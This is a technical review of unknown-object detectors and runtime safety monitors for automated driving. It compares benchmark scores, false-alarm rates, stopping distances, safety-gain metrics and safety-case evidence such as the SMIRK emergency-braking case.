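A car could avoid many off-road false alarms by searching for unknown objects only on the road. The benchmarks take the road region from human labels, but a car would need another network to predict it. If the predicted region excluded a mattress on the road or an object at the kerb, the detector would never examine it. Road-only scores are therefore close to the performance in a car only if the predicted region is nearly perfect.

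### Training on different streets

ISSU tests each detector once after training on the benchmark's own images and once after training on Cityscapes, and Delić and colleagues report both results. The table gives the results, in percent, for road obstacles in the benchmark's static subset.

| Detector | AP, ISSU training | AP, Cityscapes training | FPR95, ISSU training | FPR95, Cityscapes training |
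|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBAL | 92.5 | 73.6 | 1.9 | 40.8 |
| UNO | 94.0 | 66.3 | 1.2 | 90.8 |
| EAM | 95.6 | 61.4 | 1.6 | 93.4 |
| RbA | 95.8 | 76.1 | 1.7 | 68.9 |
| PixOOD | 93.1 | 92.3 | 4.3 | 5.1 |
| SAFe | 95.8 | 93.8 | 1.5 | 1.7 |

An engineer would choose RbA over PixOOD if both were trained on ISSU. When they are trained on Cityscapes instead, RbA has to flag more than two thirds of the normal pixels to catch 95% of the obstacle pixels, while PixOOD's performance hardly changes. PixOOD and SAFe both use frozen features from large pretrained models, which probably explains much of their stability, but the table can't confirm this because the two also differ from the other detectors in many other ways.

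PixOOD's advantage disappears when unknown objects can be anywhere in the image. On these general anomalies, it reached an AP of only 20.3% and an FPR95 of 39.4% with ISSU training. With Cityscapes training, its AP fell to 11.4% and its FPR95 rose to 73.7%. ISSU labels the known classes too, so these results are better evidence of a real weakness off the road than the whole-frame test on LostAndFound. RbA's AP was much higher, at 79.1% with ISSU training and 56.4% with Cityscapes training, but its FPR95 after Cityscapes training was 80.7%. SAFe had the lowest FPR95 after Cityscapes training, at 16.9%, with an AP of 32.1%.

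False alarms also damage the ordinary label map, and ISSU can measure this because it labels both known classes and unknown objects. Open IoU scores the known classes after removing the labels from every pixel the detector flags. With ISSU training, RbA's network had a mean IoU of 72.9% on the static anomaly images and an open IoU of 67.8% at the threshold that catches 95% of the unknown pixels. After Cityscapes training, these figures were 57.5% and 11.9%, so a car using that threshold would lose most of its description of the street.

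The static images are also easier. On obstacles in ISSU's temporal subset, RbA's AP was 57.2% even when trained on ISSU, compared with 83.1% for PixOOD and 87.4% for SAFe.

### Small rates and borrowed thresholds

An FPR95 of 0.1% over a full 2048 × 1024 image amounts to about 2,100 false-positive pixels per frame, more than the average LostAndFound obstacle covers. These pixels could form one false object 46 pixels square or 42 patches of 50 pixels each. If the rate applies only to the road in a LostAndFound image, it amounts to about 320 pixels. The same percentage can therefore mean very different numbers of false alarms, and how many of these would disturb the driving depends on how the car groups them over space and time.

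FPR95 also depends on a threshold that can be found only with the labels of the test objects, and a car has no such labels for the obstacles it is about to meet. The whole-object scores in SegmentMeIfYouCan have the same problem. By default, the benchmark converts anomaly scores into regions using the threshold that gives the best pixel F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) on the test labels.

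If every normal pixel in the test images scores below 0.30 and every obstacle pixel above 0.32, AP is 100%, and any threshold between those values separates the two groups perfectly. But an engineer who had chosen a threshold of 0.35 on other images would miss every obstacle pixel that scores between 0.32 and 0.35. On a wet road where asphalt scores 0.33, even a threshold that was perfect on the test images would flag the whole lane. Shoeb and colleagues criticize the benchmarks for not showing this sensitivity to the threshold. A better test would fix the threshold on separate images and then report misses and false alarms on the test set. Delić and colleagues do choose one threshold on validation data, to separate individual objects.

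### Pixels and whole objects

Because pixel scores can hide missed small objects, SegmentMeIfYouCan also counts regions. An obstacle counts as found if its overlap with the flagged regions exceeds a limit $\tau$. The overlap is an adjusted IoU, so one flagged region that covers two neighbouring boxes can count as finding both. A flagged region counts as false if the share of it that lies on an obstacle is no higher than $\tau$. With $TP$ obstacles found, $FN$ missed and $FP$ false regions, the score is

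$$F_1(\tau) = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FN + FP}$$

The benchmark averages the F1 score over eleven limits from 0.25 to 0.75. Entropy maximization has a pixel AP of 85.1% on the obstacle track. In tests by Chan and colleagues, it found 252 of the 388 obstacles at the most lenient limit and produced 151 false regions, about one for every two images. Its F1 was 64% at that limit. At the strictest limit, it found 141 obstacles and its F1 was 40%.

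The results that Shoeb and colleagues collected for the obstacle track show how little the two kinds of score agree.

| Detector | Pixel AP (%) | Whole-object F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RbA | 95.1 | 57.4 |
| UEM | 94.4 | 43.3 |
| UNO | 93.2 | 77.7 |
| LR | 92.0 | 78.4 |
| PixOOD | 88.9 | 50.8 |
| DaCUP | 81.5 | 46.0 |

UEM ranks second by AP but last by F1, below a detector whose AP is 13 points lower. F1 is closer to what matters for a car, although the borrowed threshold affects it too.

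Before counting regions, the default procedure also deletes every flagged region smaller than 50 pixels on the obstacle track, or 500 on the anomaly track. Chan and colleagues based these limits on the smallest labelled objects and let participants submit their own regions instead of using the default procedure. Shoeb and colleagues object that the filter discards correct detections of small debris, and detecting such debris is one of the main reasons to use segmentation. The filter can also hide errors. For example, forty false regions of 49 pixels each add up to 1,960 wrong pixels, but the filter deletes them all before they are counted.

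OoDIS is harder because the detector must outline each object separately and rank its detections. On the obstacle track, SAFe has a pixel AP of 95.5%, but its object AP is 41.7%, or 66.7% if a 50% overlap counts as a match. On the anomaly track, its pixel AP is 95.9% and its object AP is 17.7%. Both object scores are the best in Delić and colleagues' comparison. Some of the gap between pixel and object scores is harmless for driving, because a car that treats two adjacent boxes as one obstacle can still avoid both.

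### Unknown objects in lidar

A mattress on the road should stand out in lidar data by its shape alone. In *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025) tested this with a vehicle carrying eight cameras and a 128-beam lidar. They recorded 70 sequences with unknown objects, 19 for validation and 51 for a hidden test set. Each scan has around 100,000 points, and usually only a few dozen lie on an unknown object.

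Nekrasov and colleagues' evaluation treats off-road objects more carefully than the whole-frame test on LostAndFound does. They checked that no test object appeared in the training data, and they excluded bins, parking meters and lamps that appeared in the training images but that the network had not learned to label. Detectors react strongly to such objects, and counting those reactions as errors would have distorted the scores.

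Methods developed for camera images did very badly on the hidden test. RbA had an AP of 0.8%, maximum logit 1.0% and an ensemble of three networks 5.2%. The networks often labelled large unknown objects as pedestrians or vehicles with high confidence. The ensemble came first here but was near the bottom on camera images, which is another reason not to dismiss ensembles because of one benchmark.

Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection*, raised the AP to 61.3% and cut FPR95 to 3.3%. They create stand-in obstacles by lifting patches of road in the training scans into random smooth bumps. A small added network adjusts the anomaly score according to the pattern of class logits, because common classes such as road otherwise dominate training. On the validation set, AP was 2.1% when training used only unlabelled objects as stand-ins,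 58.7% with the full method minus the added network, and 74.2% with the full method, so most of the improvement came from how the method used stand-in objects.

The whole-object results are much weaker. On the hidden test, the method found 25.6% of the objects with an overlap of at least half, slightly fewer than maximum logit at 26.1%. Judging from the published scores, it reported far fewer false objects, about 38 for every 100 real ones, compared with about 2,300 for maximum logit. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method's outlines are imprecise, so some objects counted as missed may have been partly detected. Object recall was also about twice as high on the validation set, at 50.5%, as on the hidden test.

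Adding cameras has helped less than one might expect. *ReinSeg* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) uses lidar features to retrieve related information from the eight camera images. This raised AP on the validation set from 30.0% to 35.7%, less than half of what Li and colleagues achieved with lidar alone. Adding a module that used no images already raised AP to 33.0%. With images from a different place on the same drive, AP was still 35.0%, so little of the gain came from images of the actual object.

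Zhang and colleagues also report the number of false alarms at their FPR95 of 10.6%. Across 1,960 scans, the detector wrongly flags 20.55 million normal points. In an average scan, it flags about 10,500 normal points while detecting about 42 of the 45 points on unknown objects. At the lower FPR95 of Li and colleagues on the same validation set, a detector would still flag roughly 1,400 normal points per scan.

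Nekrasov and colleagues labelled objects up to 150 metres away but scored only those within 50 metres, because one of their training datasets has no labels beyond that distance. A car at 100 km/h covers 50 metres in 1.8 seconds. The scoring also excludes objects with fewer than five lidar points, which removes some of the small and distant debris.

### Staged objects on quiet roads

Road debris contributed to more than 50,000 crashes and 125 deaths a year between 2011 and 2014, according to AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety figures cited by Nekrasov and colleagues. Such hazards are hard to record in real traffic because they are rare, and creating them there would be dangerous. In Spotting the Unexpected, 68 of the 70 sequences are staged. One person placed the objects on a quiet, low-speed road while two others watched for traffic from either end. If a vehicle approached, the team stopped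 recording and cleared the road. The test car drove at no more than 50 km/h.

Because of these precautions, the objects lie still and in plain view on a road with little traffic, as they also do in LostAndFound and the SegmentMeIfYouCan obstacle track. None of these tests measures how soon a detector would flag a ladder sliding off a lorry or a deer stepping out from behind a parked van. Shoeb and colleagues consider the existing camera benchmarks saturated and call for new ones with moving and partly hidden objects, recorded with several sensors. The anomaly track does include animals, but each appears in a single photograph, so the track cannot test whether a detector follows them from one frame to the next.

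## From an alarm to a driving action

A runtime monitor checks the perception network's output during driving and raises an alarm when it looks unreliable. For an unknown object, the process starts with anomaly scores for individual pixels and ends with the car slowing, stopping or steering. Before the car reacts, the system has to establish that the pixels belong to a solid object in the car's path. Each check removes false alarms but takes time and can also discard a real obstacle, such as a mattress.

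### From pixels to an obstacle in the lane

Designs differ, but a monitor that looks for unknown objects on the road could work like this:

1. The detector gives each pixel an anomaly score, and the monitor keeps the pixels above a threshold.
2. The monitor groups neighbouring pixels into objects.
3. It estimates where each object stands on the ground and drops those outside the car's path.
4. It follows the remaining objects over several frames and drops those that vanish.
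5. It compares them with lidar or radar data.
6. The planner chooses a response.

In SAFe, Delić and colleagues group touching flagged pixels into patches and replace each patch with the best-fitting outline from SAM 3. If a patch contains several objects, they add further outlines, as long as each covers at least 10% of the area still unaccounted for. This keeps two crates on either side of a lane separate. If the monitor merged them, the planner might treat the road as blocked even though the car could drive between them.

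The path check can be simple. In *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) had a simulated car brake whenever the box around a pedestrian overlapped a fixed region of the image in front of the car. A fixed region fails in bends, so a real system would use the planned path. It would also need the distance to each object. A common shortcut estimates this distance by assuming that the object touches a flat road at its lowest flagged pixel, but the estimate is wrong on a hill or when the detector misses the object's lower edge. An object beside the path, such as a dog on the pavement, may also move into it.

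Lidar measures shape, so it can tell a crate from a patch of fresh tar that looks equally dark in the camera image. It helps less with flat cardboard, or with distant objects that return only a few points. Suppose the camera detects 90% of obstacles and lidar detects 80%, and their misses are independent. A monitor that requires both sensors to agree finds only 72% of obstacles. One that accepts an alarm from either finds 98% but passes on the false alarms of both. The car could slow down when one sensor raises an alarm and brake hard only when both do.

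### Ninety false alarms an hour

A camera that records 25 frames a second produces 90,000 frames an hour. If a monitor raises a false alarm in 0.1% of them, the car gets 90 false alarms an hour, or one every 40 seconds.

Suppose the monitor accepts an alarm only if it appears in three frames in a row. At 50 km/h the car moves only 56 cm between frames, so a tar patch that looks strange in one frame usually looks strange in the next. If the 90 false alarms come from nine tar patches, each flagged in ten consecutive frames, the rule delays each of the nine alarms by two frames and removes none. If errors in different frames were independent, the chance of three in a row would be 0.001³, or one in a billion, and the car would have a false alarm about once in 11,000 hours.

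The rule removes brief flicker, but detections of real obstacles flicker too. If a detector has an independent 80% chance of flagging a distant crate in each frame, it has only a 51% chance of flagging it in all three frames. Requiring only two of the three raises this to 90%. Waiting for two more frames takes 80 milliseconds, during which the car travels 1.1 metres.

Missed detections also come in runs. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) describes a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The car's tracker retains detected objects between frames, but it loses the vehicle after nine consecutive missed detections, and the cars collide after five more. Fourteen misses in a row would practically never happen if each frame had an independent 10% chance of a miss, but low sun that blinds the camera for two seconds could easily cause them.

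### What each response costs

| Response | When it suits | Cost if the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | The object is distant or doubtful | About 5 seconds for every 100 m at 30 km/h instead of 50 |
| Stop | The object is confirmed and blocks the lane | A car behind may run into the vehicle |
| Steer round | The space beside the object is free | The car takes space that a cyclist or oncoming traffic may need |
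| Hand over to the driver | Several seconds remain | The driver may take later alarms less seriously |
| Ask a remote operator | The car is already standing or crawling | The car may block the lane until somebody answers |

An unnecessary emergency stop can cause the kind of crash the monitor is meant to prevent. Suppose another car follows 15 metres behind at 50 km/h, and its driver takes 1.2 seconds to react. That car travels 17 metres before it starts braking, so it hits the car in front even if both brake equally hard.

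Handing control to the driver is too slow for an obstacle that is already close. At 50 km/h, the car travels 69 metres in the five seconds a driver might need to look up and understand the scene. A handover is better suited to conditions that worsen gradually, such as thickening fog. Handing over to a remote operator is also slow and requires a working data connection.

A car can start with the mildest response while it continues checking. In *Defensive Perception*, Vogt, Buehler and Schutera (2023) propose several uncertainty thresholds. As uncertainty rises, the system first issues a notification, then slows the vehicle, and finally brings it into a safe state. Braking gently at 2 m/s² for one second slows a car from 50 to 43 km/h and lets the monitor check 25 more frames. If the alarm is false, the braking has had little effect on the passengers.

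### Stopping distance and running time

The distance a car needs to stop is

$$d = v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

where $v$ is its speed, $t$ the reaction time and $a$ the deceleration. At 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s, a reaction time of 0.5 seconds uses up 6.9 metres. Braking at 7 m/s² takes another 13.8, for a total of about 21 metres. At 100 km/h the total is 69 metres, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

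If the reaction time does not include the detector's running time, the car travels further before it brakes. The table shows how much further at 50 km/h.

| Detector | Time per image | Extra distance |
|---|---|---|
| PixOOD, accelerated | 13 ms | 0.2 m |
| PixOOD, original scoring | 240 ms | 3.3 m |
| SAFe without mask refinement | About 1.9 s | 27 m |
| SAFe, complete | 7.7 s | 107 m |

The PixOOD times come from de Martino and colleagues, who ran a small version on the Jetson AGX Orin, an embedded computer. The original implementation spends most of its time calculating the final scores on the CPU, one class after another. They moved this step to the GPU, replaced the calculation with precomputed score maps, and compiled the whole system for the hardware. Their version processes 75 images a second, three times their target of 25. The times exclude loading and normalizing the image.

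The speed depends on shrinking the images to 640 pixels wide. This reduces an average LostAndFound obstacle from about 41 pixels across to 13, slightly less than one PixOOD patch. The accelerated detector's 87% average precision on LostAndFound was measured on full-size images, so it does not apply to the 13-millisecond version. At 896 pixels wide, the system takes 28 milliseconds, which still adds only 0.4 metres.

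SAFe ran at full resolution on a workstation graphics card. Refining masks with SAM 3 takes three quarters of its running time, but even without that step, the car would travel further than its total stopping distance before the first alarm.

### Errors or unfamiliar inputs

Detectors of unknown objects look for things that differ from the training data. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that this is the wrong target for a monitor. Because a monitor is meant to stop wrong predictions, they argue that researchers should measure how many wrong predictions it rejects and how many right ones it accepts. They call an input "out of model scope" when the network gets it wrong, even if the input resembles the training data.

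A network often works well on unfamiliar images. In an example from Guérin and colleagues, brightening photographs by a factor of two lowered accuracy from 94% to 80%. A monitor that rejected all the brightened photographs would wrongly reject four out of five. A network can also fail on images that closely resemble its training data. If it misses a pedestrian on a sunny German street, a monitor that checks only for unfamiliar scenes won't catch the mistake. Guérin and colleagues also object that nobody can say exactly where "unfamiliar" begins.

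They tested six monitors on two network designs and 27 sets of unfamiliar images with new classes, alterations or deliberate attacks. They concluded that good results at detecting unfamiliar images can give a false impression of safety and do not show which monitor catches the most errors. They also found that monitors work better when fitted only on the training examples that the network gets right.

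Later work has mostly adopted or refined this view. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose alarm thresholds, judges monitors by whether they reject wrong predictions and accept right ones, wherever the inputs come from. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), by Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, including Guérin, retains monitors for unfamiliar inputs within the operational design domain (ODD), alongside separate monitors for conditions outside it and for signs of error inside the network. Under its definitions, the energy score and the Mahalanobis distance are error monitors because they use the network's outputs or internal features.

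The argument is weaker for unknown objects, because any label that the network gives a mattress is an error. Judging a monitor by the errors it catches can even conceal its failure to detect the mattress. A test with Cityscapes labels would skip the mattress as void. Suppose a test did count it, and a million pixels contained 50,000 ordinary errors and 3,000 mattress pixels. A monitor that caught all the ordinary errors, most of them along harmless edges, but missed the whole mattress would still catch 94% of the errors. Error counts are a sensible basis for judging a monitor only if they reflect how much harm each error could do.

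### Safety gain, remaining hazard and lost availability

Guerin and colleagues (2022) define three measures that allow for differences in harm. They compare the network alone ($f$), the network with a monitor ($f,m$) and an ideal network without errors ($f^*$). $S$ is the safety that follows from an output, $M$ is the progress of the trip, and the bars denote averages over the test cases:

$$\text{safety gain} = \overline{S_{f,m} - S_f}$$

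$$\text{remaining hazard} = \overline{S_{f^*} - S_{f,m}}$$

$$\text{lost availability} = \overline{M_f - M_{f,m}}$$

The simplest version treats every wrong output as equally dangerous. If a network is wrong on 200 of 1,000 images, and a monitor rejects 120 of these along with 50 correct ones, the safety gain is 0.12, the remaining hazard is 0.08 and the lost availability is 0.05. The safety gain and remaining hazard add up to 0.20, the hazard without the monitor.

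Guerin and colleagues then measured the effect on driving in CARLA, a driving simulator. A pedestrian steps out from between parked cars, and an object detector has to trigger the emergency brake. The monitor stops the car if image contrast drops too low or if a bounding box appears implausibly from one frame to the next. They ran the scene 53 times with faults such as smoke, sun flare and noise.

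| What counts | Safety gain | Remaining hazard | Lost availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in single frames | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

On single frames, the monitor caught three quarters of the errors and rarely interfered. In the simulated drives, it prevented only half the accidents and cut driving time by 80%. Each run had 220 frames, and one false alarm was enough to end it, so even a low false-alarm rate per frame stopped many drives. The simulation also exaggerates some effects, because the car stops instantly when the brake engages and never sets off again. Only 15% of the runs would have ended in an accident without the monitor, so the safety result depends on about eight runs.

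False alarms can also make a system less safe. In another of their tests, a drone used semantic segmentation to choose an emergency landing site, and a monitor checked each candidate again at higher resolution. The monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when measured for each candidate separately, but only a third when measured for the final landing site. If the monitor rejects a good site, the drone may have to open its parachute wherever it is. A car that gives up a free lane because of a false alarm could face a similar problem.

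### Monitors tested on street images

The earlier experiments explored ways of turning uncertainty into an alarm, but did not include a car that reacted to the alarm. In *Learning Uncertainty for Safety-Oriented Semantic Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, Besnier, Picard and Briot (2021) trained a second network, the observer, which runs alongside the segmentation network and learns to match its predictions where they are reliable and to differ from them elsewhere. A large difference between the two networks' probabilities can then trigger a fallback.

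On CamVid, each method's threshold was set so that 95% of accepted pixels were correct. The observer then accepted 87.3% of the correct pixels, compared with 88.2% for dropout with 50 passes and 81.0% for softmax confidence. It ran about 20 times as fast as dropout. Under artificial sun glare, dropout accepted only 0.1% of the correct pixels, while an observer trained on glare accepted 68.4% and one trained on random patches accepted 46.7%. But if a car used its fallback whenever less than 75% of the image counted as reliable, the observer would trigger it on 23% of the ordinary test images.

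Vogt and colleagues' rolling version of dropout saves computing time by making only one pass per frame. It compares the predictions of the last few frames, which assumes that consecutive frames show almost the same scene. At 30 frames a second, the uncertainty over three frames was 0.033, compared with 0.022 for three passes on a single frame. At lower frame rates it rose as high as 0.058, because the scene had moved further between frames. The measured uncertainty could therefore be higher in a fast car than in a slow one, even in equally clear weather.

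Ordinary dropout with five passes gave a fairly good guide to an image's error, even in networks trained only on daytime or clear-weather images. The rank correlation between an image's average uncertainty and its error was 0.77 at night, 0.71 in rain and 0.66 in snow, where 1 is a perfect match in ranking. An average over the whole image can reveal nightfall, but a single object such as a mattress covers too few pixels to change it noticeably.

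In *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2024) asked how much of an image a monitor has to reject to make the rest reliable. They measured the Mahalanobis distance of each pixel's output from the typical outputs for its predicted class, and rejected the pixels whose outputs were furthest away. They defined risk as 1 minus the IoU of the accepted pixels, and coverage as the share of pixels accepted. Their example of a safety requirement was a risk of at most 15% and a coverage of at least 50%.

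The table gives coverage at a risk of 15% for three networks trained on Cityscapes. DeepLab appears with a small and a large encoder.

| Test images | PSPNet | DeepLab, small | DeepLab, large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, validation | 99.2% | 98.2% | 98.7% |
| Karlsruhe, validation | 86.2% | 46.4% | 93.5% |
| Southeast Germany | 0.3% | 0.01% | 42.7% |
| United States | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

On Cityscapes, the networks already had a risk of only 18% to 20%, so the monitor had to reject few pixels. On American streets, the networks made far more errors, and the monitor had to reject almost every pixel to meet the limit. Even the best network had a risk of 28.6% when half the pixels were kept. PSPNet's risk sometimes rose as the monitor became stricter, which means the monitor was discarding correct pixels faster than wrong ones. Differences in cameras and labelling rules may explain part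 of the decline. But the results are also optimistic, because Henriksson and colleagues set the range of thresholds separately for each image, which they call infeasible during driving.

The fuzzy monitor of Salvi and colleagues uses conditions instead of pixels. It groups images by properties such as weather, road type, time of day, brightness and contrast, and learns in which groups an object detector tends to miss objects. People can read the resulting rules. For example, the detector was unreliable in one group of dark city streets at night, so Salvi and colleagues excluded that group from the ODD. They then compared the monitor with four others on images from the remaining conditions.

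| Monitor | Gain, any missed object | Lost availability | Gain, dangerous misses | Lost availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random alarms | 0.202 | 0.236 | 0.0015 | 0.431 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.185 | 0.208 | 0.0022 | 0.391 |
| Decision tree | 0.193 | 0.206 | 0.0011 | 0.396 |
| Neural network | 0.033 | 0.050 | 0.0048 | 0.769 |
| Fuzzy monitor | 0.018 | 0.014 | 0 | 0.032 |

Salvi and colleagues' monitor preserved availability, but it caught only about 4% of the images with a missed object and none of those with a dangerous miss, defined here as overlooking a stopped car ahead. Its safety gain was the lowest in both tests, although they conclude that it improves safety. Dangerous misses occurred in only about 11 images, so the zero gain there could partly be bad luck. The neural network caught most of these misses, but only by raising an alarm on 77% of all images. Weather and brightness may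 contain too little information to predict whether a detector will miss a particular car.

### Three monitors on a runway

The most systematic comparison, from April 2026, concerns aircraft. Dario and colleagues trained a small object detector to find the runway in synthetic images of landings. Their three monitors worked in sequence:

- The ODD monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and angle were within the permitted range.
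- The input monitor rejected images with unusual brightness, saturation, edges or entropy (here a measure of variation in the image).
- The error monitor checked whether the detector's logits fell within ranges recorded for correct detections.

The 2,212 test images showed 79 runways that were absent from training. The detector was wrong on 20.2% of them. The last two columns follow from the published scores.

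| Monitor | Safety gain | Remaining hazard | Lost availability | Errors caught | Images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 23% | 21% |
| Input | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 20% | 19% |
| Error | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 20% | 11% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 48% | 41% |

The ODD and input monitors did little better than chance, since rejecting a fifth of the images at random would catch about a fifth of the errors. The error monitor caught nearly twice as many errors as random rejection would have. This supports Guérin's argument, at least for images without added faults. Together, the three monitors caught about half the errors but also rejected 39% of the images the detector got right. Dario and colleagues consider this availability too low for safety-critical use.

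The results changed with added blur, fog, noise or excessive brightness. With heavy noise, the detector failed on 82% of the images. The input monitor rejected them all, while the error monitor caught only 6% of the failures. In the thickest fog, the detector was still right on 71% of the images, but the input monitor rejected 95% of them. It detected the fog without distinguishing which foggy images would cause an error.

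Dario and colleagues consider such rejections acceptable because corrupted images are rare. But these images may be common in a foggy region, and a car cannot discard each one and carry on. This kind of input monitor would be better suited to lowering the speed limit for the whole drive than to triggering the brakes.

### Deliberate attacks

An attacker can distort the uncertainty estimate as well as the prediction. In the adversarial attacks that Guérin and colleagues describe, the network fails with high confidence, so a monitor based on confidence may not raise an alarm. Dario and colleagues add that the changes to the image can be too small for people to notice, so a check on brightness or contrast may also miss them. Some proposed defences test whether a prediction stays the same after harmless changes to the image. A second sensor may also help, since a pattern that causes errors in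 a camera network does not necessarily change what lidar measures. But an attacker who knows how the monitor works can try to evade it too, so good results on accidental faults do not show that the monitor will detect attacks.

### Giving the alarm to a planner

Even when an alarm is correct, the planner has trouble predicting how the object will move, because such predictions usually depend on the object's class. It can predict that a pole will stay where it is and that a pedestrian will walk, but an unknown object could be a mattress or a deer. If the planner assumes that an object one metre wide might move sideways at 2 m/s in either direction, then after two seconds the object could be anywhere in a strip nine metres wide, and the car has to keep out of all of it. The car would then stop for many objects that it could easily have passed. Tracking the object over several frames can narrow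 the strip.

Passing the alarm's certainty to the planner also helps. Suppose hitting the object carries a penalty of 1,000, an unnecessary hard stop 20 and an unnecessary slowdown 1. If either response would prevent the collision, slowing down is worthwhile once the probability of a real obstacle exceeds 0.1%, while a hard stop needs 2%. An early, uncertain alarm can therefore be useful if the planner can take its uncertainty into account. An anomaly score must first be converted into such a probability, and the conversion may fail when the weather changes.

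Delić et al. name collision avoidance and fallback planning as uses for anomaly scores, but leave consistency between video frames and the connection to vehicle control to future work. Most of the monitor experiments are also open-loop, meaning that the alarm does not affect the images that follow. Besnier et al., Vogt et al., Henriksson et al. and Salvi et al. all used recorded images, and Dario et al. judged each landing image separately. Fu and Chen's conformal risk predictions, tested in simulated scenarios, come closer to what a planner needs.

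The CARLA test was closed-loop because the alarm changed what the car did. However, the monitor used image contrast and the consistency of boxes, not segmentation uncertainty, and the hazard was a pedestrian, a known class. To test whether using an anomaly map prevents collisions with unknown objects, researchers could simulate the same drives with and without a monitor that uses the map, place a mattress on the road in some of them, and compare collisions, hard stops and lost time.

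## What a monitor contributes to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in its operational design domain (ODD). *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes safety cases as the most widely used way to decide when a system is safe enough. Engineers start with safety requirements for the whole vehicle, work out how each component could contribute to a hazard, and derive requirements for that component. They then collect evidence that the component meets its requirements, and keep the case up to date for as long as the vehicle operates.

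In the mattress example, the top claim might be that the car does not hit solid objects in its lane. That claim depends on the perception system detecting such objects early enough, which may depend on a monitor catching what the segmentation network mislabels. The monitor's average precision on a benchmark supports only this last step. The safety case also needs evidence that the alarm arrives in time, that the planner reacts to it, and that false alarms do not cause crashes.

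### What the standards ask

*A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) explains how two international standards divide the hazards between them. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions of electrical and electronic components, such as a broken camera cable. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken but the specification or performance is inadequate, or when people misuse the system in foreseeable ways. A network that labels a mattress as road is working as built, so the error falls under ISO 21448.

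ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers have to reduce the risk from hazardous scenarios, both known and unknown. An unknown-object detector helps with the unknown ones because it can detect an object that no engineer thought of, such as a mattress, so that the car can slow down. Developers also have to estimate how likely the remaining unknown hazards are, and a benchmark with 31 kinds of obstacle provides little evidence for that estimate.

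ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, is specific to AI in road vehicles. It requires developers to manage the training data and to argue that errors in the AI component's output do not create unreasonable risk. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, requires a safety case for the whole autonomous vehicle and measurements during operation to check whether the safety case's assumptions still hold. Neither document sets a minimum performance level for detecting unknown objects.

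The law may not set one either. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) criticized Germany's then-current legislation on supervised trials of automated driving for specifying sensing equipment but no minimum performance for AI-based perception. Who judges the evidence also varies. In the European Union, an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale, while in the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards.

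### A worked example: SMIRK

Complete safety cases for perception are rarely public. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published one in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* for SMIRK, an emergency braking system that runs only in a simulator. The safety case's top claim is that the pedestrian recognition component satisfies its safety requirements within the ODD. They made the ODD as simple as possible: a country road in clear daylight, speeds up to 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Even so, the case needed 34 documents and datasets.

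SMIRK works in four steps:

1. The radar reports an object that the car would hit within four seconds.
2. A neural network looks for a pedestrian in the camera image.
3. If it finds one, a "safety cage" checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data and whether the detection is physically plausible.
4. If the detection passes, the car brakes as hard as it can.

The main part of the cage is an autoencoder that reconstructs the part of the image around the detected pedestrian. A large reconstruction error marks the image as unfamiliar. Borg and colleagues first gave the autoencoder the whole image, but the background obscured the differences between people and other objects. They also had to switch it off for objects closer than 10 metres because its results were unreliable at that range.

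The cage can only veto braking. Borg and colleagues considered two hazards, missing a pedestrian and "ghost braking" for something that is not a pedestrian. They rated a missed pedestrian as easy to control because the driver can still brake, but nobody can counteract a sudden emergency stop, so they used the cage against ghost braking. *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2021), an earlier paper about the project, described the opposite plan, in which the cage would guard against missed pedestrians by handing control to the driver when an image looked unfamiliar. The controllability argument depends on having a driver, so it could not be used for a driverless car.

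An independent team tested the component on 208,884 simulated images showing people and shapes that the developers had not used.

| Measure | Limit | Without autoencoder | With autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per 100 images within 80 m | At most 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
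| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The autoencoder was necessary to meet the limit on false detections, and it rejected every cube and pyramid in the test. But it raised the number of images with a missed pedestrian within 80 metres from 210 to 2,972. According to the published counts, all of the additional misses were within 50 metres of the car, where a miss is most dangerous. About 92% of them involved one figure, a male construction worker. The development images showed only three people, all in casual or business clothes, so the autoencoder probably treated work clothes as a sign of an unknown object.

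For the last row of the table, the written requirement is that 99% of the sequences must have no more than one miss, but the test allowed 3% to fail instead of 1%. The detector alone meets the 1% limit, but the version with the autoencoder does not.

In the simulated drives, SMIRK braked in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car barely slowed down. SMIRK never braked for the basic shapes. Repeating the scenarios with small random changes gave no new failures.

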